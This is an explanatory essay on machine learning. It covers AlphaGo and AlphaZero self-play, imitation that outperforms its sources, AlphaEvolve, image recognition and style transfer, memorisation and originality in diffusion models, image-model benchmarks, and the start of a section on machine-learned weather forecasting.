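1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until reaching a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Use the move-predicting network to give each legal move there a starting probability.
3. Estimate who will win from there, by averaging the output of the winner-predicting network with the result of one quick game played to the end by a much simpler model.
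4. Add the estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

At the end, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. "Most promising" in the first step means the highest value of

average result + probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move),

where a constant, here set to 1, can make the second term larger or smaller. Suppose the search has visited move A 96 times, with an average result of 0.50 and a starting probability of 0.6, and move B 4 times, with 0.45 and 0.1. Move A scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and move B scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, so the search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.45, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after five more visits the search returns to A. The search thus spends most of its time on good moves but keeps checking the neglected ones.

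In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did in its match against Garry Kasparov. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

### Self-play without human games

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged the two main networks into one. This network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Its parameters start at random, so at first its moves make no sense.

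The program then plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations of tree search before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would, since it has looked ahead. Training therefore uses the search as the network's teacher, with the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result of the game, +1 or −1, p is the probability that the network gave to a move, and π is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. If the network gave a move 0.2 and the search spent 70 per cent of its visits on it, gradient descent raises the 0.2. A better network then guides a better search, and the better search provides better training targets.

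Each training step is still prediction, with the same logarithmic loss used to train a spam filter. Unlike a spam filter, the program produces its own labels, which improve as the program does. The only outside information is the rules of Go, which determine who won each finished game.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games of self-play. That network rated 3,055 on the Elo scale without the search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about three games in four.

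The next version, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. During games, it examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

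| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | The version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo, the champion program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
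| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 60–40 |

### Predicting the human move and finding the winning one

To find out what self-play had added, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. It correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3 per cent for a larger version trained for 40 days. Although AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting human moves, it was beating the player trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training.

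This happens because the two networks minimise different losses. In a given position, 70 per cent of strong players might choose move A, which wins 48 per cent of the time, while 30 per cent choose move B, which wins 55 per cent. An imitating network reaches its lowest loss by giving A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Its loss doesn't depend on how often each move wins, so a brilliant move that no human played counts as an error, just as a blunder does. Self-play shifts probability towards B, so the network plays better but predicts human moves less accurately.

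The human-trained network had learned from amateur games, so some of its weakness may come from its examples. But the original AlphaGo showed the same effect more directly. Its second network started as an exact copy of the imitating one, and changing its objective from matching moves to winning was enough for it to beat the imitating network four times in five.

AlphaGo Zero's style of play supports the same conclusion. During training it rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variants. It was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of forced captures that human beginners cover in their first lessons.

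AlphaGo played better when its search examined moves proposed by the imitating network rather than by the stronger, reward-trained one. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a variety of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on a single best one. For estimating who would win, however, the version based on the reward-trained network was better.

### When an imitator beats the players it learned from

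A model trained only to imitate can sometimes outplay its examples, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers to predict the next character in chess games from the website Lichess, written out as text. The training data included only the moves and result of each game, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500.

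In test games against Stockfish at reduced strength, the first two networks played at about a 1500 level, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not exceed its 1500 limit.

The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks a move from the network's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and four mistakes 0.1 each. At temperature 1, the program blunders 40 per cent of the time, as often as the players it copies. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the best move and 0.01 for each mistake. These add up to 0.40, so the best move's probability rises to 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. Near temperature zero, the program almost always plays the best move.

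Low temperature thus works like a majority vote among the players in the data. A weak player may choose sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one bad move, but different players make different bad moves, so the vote discards them. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

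They also proved that, in a simplified setting where each example is equally likely to come from any of the players, a network sampled at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of them. Such a network reproduces the average of the players, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it.

A vote corrects mistakes only if the players make different ones. If 55 per cent of players fall for the same trap, a network avoids it 45 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and never avoids it near temperature zero. This may be why the third network failed to improve. In common positions, the moves in its training data varied less than those in the data for the weaker groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

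In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voting and two other ways a model can outperform its sources, using a small language model and simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. In the voting test, with 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one kept recurring. A model can also surpass every expert if each writes mostly about what they know, since most of the text on law, for example, then comes from lawyers. The third way is to combine facts known to different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. All three require a sufficiently varied group of experts.

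These results weaken the claim that imitation has a ceiling at the level of the best person imitated, but they do not make imitation equivalent to self-play. Lichess starts every newcomer at a rating of 1500, so the chess networks reached the level of an ordinary online player, while AlphaZero went unbeaten in 100 games against the strongest program of its day. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Combining facts goes further than a vote, but the separate facts still need to be in the data. A program that learns by self-play can try a move nobody has made and use the rules to check whether it wins.

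### General algorithm, narrow player

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. This is true of the training algorithm, which worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go far better than any human but can do nothing else. It outputs 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, so it cannot represent a chess move.

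Silver and colleagues list what AlphaGo Zero was given before training: the legal moves in every position, the effect of each move, the way to score a finished game, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. To teach it a different game, someone would have to replace these items.

The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, which let the program play 4.9 million games in three days. They also provide an exact score that everyone accepts. Both are hard to get outside games, and a court deciding on bail, for example, has neither. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have since argued that learning from experience will, in general, take AI far beyond what it can learn from human data. But few activities provide experience that is as easy to generate and as clearly scored as experience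 in Go.

### A language model with an automatic scorer

One way to apply such methods more widely is to have a language model propose the solutions, as in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of candidate programs and uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones. A second program, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next round. The language model suggests options worth testing, as the move-predicting network did in AlphaGo, and the scoring program takes the place of the rules of Go. The language model's parameters stay fixed, unlike in reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

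Because a language model can write code for almost any field, the same system works on very different problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve delivery routes. The new routes are 10.4 per cent more efficient than the company's already heavily optimised ones and save more than 15,000 km of driving a year. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid. The network now finds a workable plan in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. In DNA sequencing, AlphaEvolve cut one type of error by 30 per cent. Outsiders can now build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

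In a successor, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) used teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 to redesign algorithms for quantum computers. A design that used little computation but gave the wrong result would score well if only the amount of computation counted, so each design also needed a computer-checked proof of correctness. For a simulation used in fusion research, the agents cut the amount of computation by a factor of 11.8 and the memory from 5,650 to 4,338 error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. They made another routine, which many quantum algorithms use, 290 times faster.

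Work on matrix multiplication shows more clearly how much such a search contributes. Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have been lowering the exponent since 1969. In August, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60 per cent of that reduction came from reformulating the problem and applying gradient descent. The rest came from AlphaEvolve's later refinement of the procedure.

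Two months later OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, a drop roughly 750 times as large. The proof started from identities for multiplying polynomials, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) recounts, whereas AlphaEvolve had been tuning the last stage of a method that mathematicians had used for 40 years. AlphaEvolve's scorer could reward better numbers within that method, but not a switch to a different one. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a November preprint in which OpenAI argues that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Computers have checked only part of that proof. If all of it holds, no method can lower the bound any further.

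Writing the scorer can also be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules already define a win.

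## Image networks: from recognising photographs to producing pictures in a style

Image networks learn from examples both to recognise objects and to produce pictures in a style. AlphaGo's method doesn't work for either task, because nobody has a formula that scores how well a picture shows a horse or how closely it matches an artist's style. Some image networks label what a photograph shows, which is discriminative learning, like the logistic regression spam filter. Others produce new pictures from a written description, which is generative. The features a network learns for recognising objects also describe style, although nobody trains it to do that.

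### From pixels to parts

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about whether the photograph shows a leopard, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly every number. Programs for recognising objects therefore used to rely on features that engineers designed, such as counts of edges in each direction.

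*ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network that learned its own features from 1.2 million photographs. The photographs came from a contest called ImageNet, and each had one of 1,000 labels, such as "leopard" or "container ship". The network had 60 million parameters in eight layers.

The first five layers are convolutional: each slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole image. For example, a filter might cover three pixels in a row, with weights −1, 0 and +1. Where the brightnesses are 10, 10 and 10, its output is 0. Where they rise from 10 to 50 to 90, its output is 80. The filter therefore detects places where the image gets brighter from left to right, and its outputs form a new grid, called a feature map, that records where those places are. Because the same weights apply everywhere,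 a filter learned from edges in one part of the image also works in every other part.

The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's feature maps, so it can combine edges into corners, or many parallel edges into a texture such as fur or brick. Later layers combine textures and shapes into parts, such as eyes and wheels. The last three layers convert these features into 1,000 probabilities, one for each label.

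Nobody labelled the edges, fur or wheels. The filters start with random weights, and training uses the same logarithmic loss as the spam filter. When the network assigns a low probability to "leopard" for a photograph of a leopard, gradient descent adjusts the weights in every layer. A filter that responds to spots helps to separate leopards from lions, so training on the labels moves some weights towards detecting spots. Edges help to identify nearly every class, so filters that detect them come to dominate the first layer.

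On new photographs, the network's top answer was wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, and the correct label was missing from its top five answers 17.0 per cent of the time. Krizhevsky and colleagues described these error rates as considerably better than the previous best. Deep learning soon became the usual method for recognising images.

### Separating style from content

Three years later, in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge used a similar network, with 19 layers, to repaint photographs. They kept its parameters fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a picture, starting from random noise, until the picture produced the same feature maps as a given photograph.

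Matching the feature maps of an early layer reproduced the photograph almost pixel for pixel, while matching those of a late layer preserved the objects and their arrangement but changed the fine detail. Gatys and colleagues therefore used the late feature maps to measure content.

A measure of style should ignore where things are in the picture. They used the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of features:

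G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk,

where F_ik is the strength of feature i at position k. An entry is large if two features tend to occur in the same places. Suppose there are only two features, curved strokes and the colour yellow, and only four positions in the picture:

| Picture | Strokes at positions 1–4 | Yellow at positions 1–4 | Strokes × yellow, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
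| B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

All three pictures contain equal amounts of stroke and yellow. A and B have identical Gram matrices because their strokes are yellow, even though the strokes are in different places. C has its strokes in the same places as A, but none of them are yellow, so by this measure its style is different. The real network has many features in each layer, and Gatys and colleagues compared Gram matrices from five layers, which cover patterns from fine brushwork to fairly large shapes.

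To repaint a photograph, they minimised

α × (difference in content from the photograph) + β × (difference in style from the painting).

A photograph of riverside houses in Tübingen kept its layout but took its colours and local shapes from van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, or from works by Turner, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The separation of content from style isn't complete. Usually no picture matches both the photograph's content and the painting's style perfectly, and when style is weighted heavily, hardly anything of the photograph remains.

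Gatys and colleagues suggested that a network trained to label objects may learn a measure of style because it has to give a cat the same label in any light and any colour. Features that separate what an image shows from how it looks would help it do that. They didn't test this explanation.

*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) then proved that matching Gram matrices amounts to matching the distribution of features across positions in the picture, by one standard measure of the distance between distributions. Other ways of aligning the distributions can replace the Gram matrix. Style in this sense is a set of statistics about a picture's local features. It includes palette and brushwork, but not what a painter chose to paint or where they put it.

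The method needs a photograph to start from. A classifier is a discriminative model, so it can't draw new images by itself.

### Making pictures by removing noise

The earlier method for generating realistic pictures was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. By 2023 diffusion models had largely displaced GANs, according to Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. Training repeats these steps:

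1. Take an image x from the training data and choose a noise level at random.
2. Draw a random number ε for every pixel and compute √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. When a is close to 1, the image is almost intact, and when a is close to 0, almost nothing but noise is left.
3. Give the result to the network, which outputs an estimate of the noise.
4. Use the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise as the loss, and adjust the parameters by gradient descent.

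This is also prediction, but nobody has to supply labels, because the computer added the noise and already has the right answer. A single photograph can also provide an unlimited number of training examples.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. Removing all the noise in one step would leave a blur, because a network trained on squared error outputs the average of all the pictures that could be under the noise. With many small steps, the broad layout forms first and the details appear later.

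Training on captioned images lets users steer the result with text. A separate language network turns the caption into a list of numbers, and the denoiser receives them along with the noisy image. If the caption mentions a horse, a dark smudge is more likely to be a horse than a rock, so using the caption lowers the loss. After training, the user's prompt takes the caption's place.

Many programs strengthen this effect by running the network with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. If the estimate for a pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a strength of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. Marion and Wu (2026) note in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that this makes pictures look better but lowers the probability the model gives to real data.

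*PVBench* (2026) describes diffusion with transformers as the dominant design for current video generators, although a few recent systems generate video piece by piece, as a language model generates text.

### What a perfect denoiser would return

The mathematics is easiest to follow with pictures of a single pixel. Suppose the training data are two numbers, −1 and +1, and that adding noise with standard deviation σ to one of them gave x = 0.5. The estimate of the original with the lowest expected squared error is its average value given x.

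Bayes' rule gives this average, just as it gave the probability of spam. For normally distributed noise, +1 is e^(2x/σ²) times as likely as −1 to have produced x. At σ = 1 and x = 0.5, that ratio is 2.72, so the probability of +1 is 0.73 and the average is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. At σ = 0.5 the ratio is 54.6, the probability is 0.98, and the average is 0.96. The general formula is

best estimate = tanh(x/σ²),

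where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1.

We can generate a "picture" by halving the noise level at each step, where the correct update moves x halfway to the current estimate. Starting from 0.5 at σ = 1, x goes to 0.48, then 0.72, 0.86, 0.93 and so on towards 1. Any positive start ends at +1 and any negative start at −1, because the closer x gets to one of the points, the more heavily the estimate is weighted towards that point.

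Real images behave the same way. For a finite training set, the perfect denoiser returns an average of the training images, weighted towards those closer to the noisy input. As the noise shrinks, all the weight goes to one image. A perfectly trained diffusion model could therefore only return its training images.

This would be the right answer if −1 and +1 were the only possible pictures. But a set of photographs is a sample from a far larger range of possible ones, and a model that returns only the sample has failed to learn the range. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality must come from the network's failure to reach its training goal.

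A classifier can fit every training label perfectly and still do well on new photographs, but a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly produces copies of its training images. If real diffusion models make new pictures, something must stop them from fitting the data perfectly, and in a way that leads to sensible pictures instead of random errors.

### Extracting copies

Nasr and colleagues found that real models do sometimes reproduce training images. They tested Stable Diffusion, an openly available 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most duplicates in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected the model had memorised an image and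 compared the pictures with the training data.

They also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and searched both models for copies of images that resemble few others in the training data.

| Model | Training images targeted | Near-copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94, or 109 including those found by eye |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
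| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

More than half of the copies from Stable Diffusion were photographs of a recognisable person, and the attack succeeded most often with images that occurred at least 100 times in the data. These numbers don't measure how often ordinary outputs are copies. The search targeted the images most likely to be copied, which inflates the rate, but it also excluded anything short of a near-exact copy, such as a new but clearly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama.

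Small training sets led to more copying. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models and generated about a million pictures. They recovered 1,280 different training images, or about 2.5 per cent of the set. Diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs.

Removing duplicates from the training data makes a model less likely to reproduce training images but doesn't fully prevent it. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. Some newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates still reproduced training images closely except in certain regions.

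### Different photographs, the same new face

Most pictures from large models match no training image. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) directly tested what such models have learned. They split a collection of celebrity photographs into two sets with no image in common, trained a network on each, and started both networks from the same noise.

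With up to 100 photographs per set, each network returned faces from its own set. With 1,000, the networks produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that resembled no photograph in either set. Since the networks had no training image in common, they must have learned something about photographs of celebrities in general.

The agreement doesn't prove that what they learned is correct, because two networks of the same design could make the same mistakes. The method relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to assume certain patterns when the data leave several possibilities open. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks describe an image with wave-like patterns that follow its contours, and remove the waves too weak to stand out from the noise. This suits photographs, but when they trained networks on artificial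 images that called for a different description, the networks kept using some of the waves. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the finding for convolutional networks but not for transformers, which don't appear to share this bias.

A newer experiment shows how little a picture can depend on any single source. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) built diffusion models from many parts, each trained separately on a different subset of the data. To see what a model would have produced without a certain artist, they removed every part trained on that artist's work and generated the picture again from the same noise. They did this with 24 models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, and recorded the largest change that removing any one image, person or artist could cause.

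The more data a model had, the smaller this change was. In a test on black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever training image was left out. Dai and Gifford checked the method on a small scale by training 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, almost all with one training image left out, and found the same trend.

The result affects disputes about who deserves credit or payment for a generated picture, but it is narrower than the word "unattributable" suggests. Leaving any one artist's work out of the training data may not change the picture, even though leaving out every artist's work would change it completely. And if the data contain 200 copies of a photograph, a model trained without one of them can reproduce the photograph just as well, so a picture can be a copy even if removing any single image from the data would not change it.

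### Where the new pictures come from

Kamb and Ganguli attributed convolutional networks' ability to produce new pictures to two limits. At each step, such a network computes a pixel's new value only from a small window around it. It also applies the same filters everywhere, so a pixel's position matters little except near the border. These limits prevent the network from computing the perfect denoiser, and Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser it can compute.

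Their simplest example extends the two-point case. The training set consists of two pictures, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1), and the window is three by three pixels. The best estimate for each pixel is tanh(s/σ²), where s is the sum of the nine noisy values in its window. Different windows have different sums, so one corner can turn black while another turns white. In the finished pictures, every pixel is either black or white and matches the majority in its window. Broad stripes and vast numbers of irregular patterns satisfy this rule, although the training set contained neither.

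With photographs, the result is a mosaic. Each small patch comes from a training image, neighbouring patches have to fit together, and patches from different images can combine in a huge number of ways. The theory has no trained parameters apart from the size of the window, which Kamb and Ganguli measured at each noise level, but it predicts individual pictures. For each of four sets of small images, they gave the theory and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results. For the best network on each set, the median r² between the predicted and actual pictures was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

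The theory also explains why trained networks can produce trousers with three legs, a familiar fault. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so the network forms each leg without information about how many legs there already are. Images computed from the theory had the same fault, often when they started from the same noise as the networks' images.

Modern image generators add attention, the transformer's method of combining information from distant parts of the input. For a network with attention, the median r² of the patch-recombination account fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the assumption that the network returns training images. Attention seemed to form the patches into coherent objects. Recombining patches therefore explains nearly all of what small convolutional networks do, but only part of what current systems do.

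### Why training stops short of copying

Another reason models don't copy is that copying takes longer to learn than making good pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey portraits and tracked the quality of the pictures they produced and the share that were copies. Quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits there were. Copying began only after about 300 steps per portrait, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits. Between those points, the model made good, new pictures. With fewer than about 330 portraits, these figures imply that copying begins before quality levels off.

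The two-point example shows why copying is slow to learn. At σ = 0.1, the perfect denoiser's output jumps from −0.96 to +0.96 as x moves from −0.02 to +0.02. For a large training set, the perfect denoiser has steep jumps like this between neighbouring images, and neural networks generally learn smooth functions before steep ones. A smoother function that ignores the individual images is easier to learn and describes faces in general more accurately. Larger sets delayed copying even when every training step used all the portraits, so the delay wasn't caused by models processing each portrait fewer times.

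Bonnaire and colleagues used networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Marion and Wu trained networks with up to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and also found that more data delayed copying, while larger networks began copying sooner. Large models mostly don't copy, and Marion and Wu consider the reason largely settled: training ends long before copying would start. They consider it still an open question what a model learns before that point and why the results look right.

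They also found a weakness in the usual quality score, which compares the features of generated pictures with those of real ones. The score was nearly the same whether they compared a model's pictures with its training images or with images set aside, even as the model went from producing new pictures to copying its training images. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model's pictures are original.

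These results describe a whole training set at once, but a model can memorise some examples much earlier than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings, drawn from about 6.4 billion that a set of grammar-like rules allowed. The models memorised strings made of common pieces first. Removing duplicate images therefore can't guarantee privacy, because different images can share the same pieces. Unusual images aren't guaranteed privacy either, since Nasr and colleagues recovered three of them from Imagen.

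The models overused the common pieces before they began copying whole strings. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues observed the same stage in models trained on images, and they propose it as a cause of "slop", the bland sameness people complain about in AI output. Most of this research uses small pictures and no text prompts. According to *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026), there is still little research on how steering a model with extra information affects copying, although all commercial image generators are steered this way.

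### What "learns a style" means

When people say an image generator has learned van Gogh's style, they may mean that it can produce new pictures with the same statistics of colour and brushwork as his paintings. Gatys and colleagues showed in 2015 that a computer can measure such statistics, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed that a diffusion model can learn regularities that aren't specific to any one picture. It is harder to establish whether a particular model matches a particular artist, because the measures are unreliable.

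*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) tested a widely used style similarity score on pictures that four recent models made in the style of eight artists. For four of the artists, the score matched 88 of 95 generated pictures to the right artist. For the other four, it matched only 1 of 92. The results were similar for the artists' own work, where the score was right for 23 of 24 originals in the first group and 2 of 24 in the second. A low score may therefore mean only that the score doesn't distinguish that artist from others, not that the model failed to reproduce the style.

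*Back to Back with a Copy* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026) used five vision models to compare AI imitations of twelve living artists' work with the originals, and also asked the artists for their opinions. A newer generator matched the originals' subject matter more closely than an older one did, and its pictures were more varied. But texture, colour, composition and meaning are separate dimensions, so no single number can measure how close an imitation is.

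The match also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that pictures match the named artist's real style less closely as the prompt becomes more complex, and that different models produce different styles for the same name. In the models tested, a style is partly tied to the kinds of picture in which it usually appears, whereas a painter who had mastered it could apply it to a complicated scene as well as a simple one.

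### Errors of structure in the newest models

Image quality has risen quickly. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 averaged 5.25, GPT Image 1.5 averaged 7.43, and GPT Image 2 averaged 9.10. According to *LLaDA-Image* (2026), older automatic tests no longer separate the best models, because scores are close to the maximum and often don't match people's preferences.

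The remaining errors are mostly in structure, where parts must follow an exact rule as well as look right locally. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that every model tested, including the strongest, introduced garbled text and faulty geometry more often than any other errors. The letters on a misspelled sign can all be well drawn, as are the legs of the three-legged trousers.

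Counting is another weak point. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026) examined pictures for early arithmetic lessons and found that when the number of objects was large, most errors were wrong quantities. More than half of the errors by GPT Image 1, now an old model, were near misses.

Programs that check such pictures also miscount. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) compared automatic counts with human ones. The language model GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 94 per cent of valid traffic-light pictures but only 60 per cent of valid clover pictures, where it tended to count too many leaflets. Such mistakes were enough to reverse the human ranking of two image generators, so small differences between models on automatic counting tests mean little.

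*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent video models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, as markedly better than the previous generation. Its prompts come from filmed physical events, so evaluators can compare the generated video with what really happened. *PVBench* goes further and measures the motion of individual objects, since a clip can look sharp and convincing while something in it moves impossibly.

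The hardest current test of still images is *GenOlympiad* (2026), whose tasks include pictures that require a calculation, follow a system of symbols or contradict how the world normally looks. Under strict marking, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9, the best of the image models compared, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0. A smaller program built to rewrite prompts made almost no difference. Evidently, once a language model had worked out what the pictures should contain, GPT-Image-2.5 could draw many that it had previously got wrong.

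## Weather forecasting: one best guess or many possible futures

A weather forecast can be checked a few days later, whereas a generated picture of a horse has no single right answer to check it against. Weather also allows a closer comparison of predicting and generating than the earlier cases, because Google DeepMind has trained both kinds of model on the same decades of data. Its GraphCast model produces one forecast from a given starting point, while GenCast and its successors produce many different ones, much as an image generator produces different pictures from the same prompt.

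### Four decades of reconstructed weather

To make a conventional forecast, a supercomputer starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the physical equations for moving air and heat in short time steps. The usual standard of comparison is the forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. When DeepMind built its first models, the centre produced one detailed forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of 50 others, ENS. Each ensemble member starts from slightly different conditions, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere and small errors grow quickly.

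GraphCast and GenCast learn from past weather and contain none of these equations. Learning this way requires complete records, but weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps. DeepMind therefore used ERA5, an archive in which the European centre reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics model's forecasts. Its grid has just over a million points, spaced about 28 km apart at the equator. For each moment, GraphCast uses 227 numbers per point, including temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere, for a total of about 235 million numbers.

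Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained a network with 36.7 million parameters on archived weather from 1979 to 2017. The network takes two snapshots of the world's weather, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. The archive already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and archived weather, averaged over the grid. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast runs this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input. This takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

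### The storm in the middle

Suppose a storm will pass either 100 km west or 100 km east of a town, with equal probability, and a model has to name one position, g km east of the town. The expected squared error is

½(g − 100)² + ½(g + 100)² = g² + 10,000.

The average squared error is lowest at g = 0, where it equals 10,000. Forecasting either track gives 20,000, because the forecast is exactly right half the time and 200 km off the other half. So the forecast with the least squared error puts the storm over the town, where it won't go. If the odds favour the eastern track 70 to 30, the best guess moves to 40 km east of the town, and the storm won't go there either. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the average is the correct answer when squared error is the loss.

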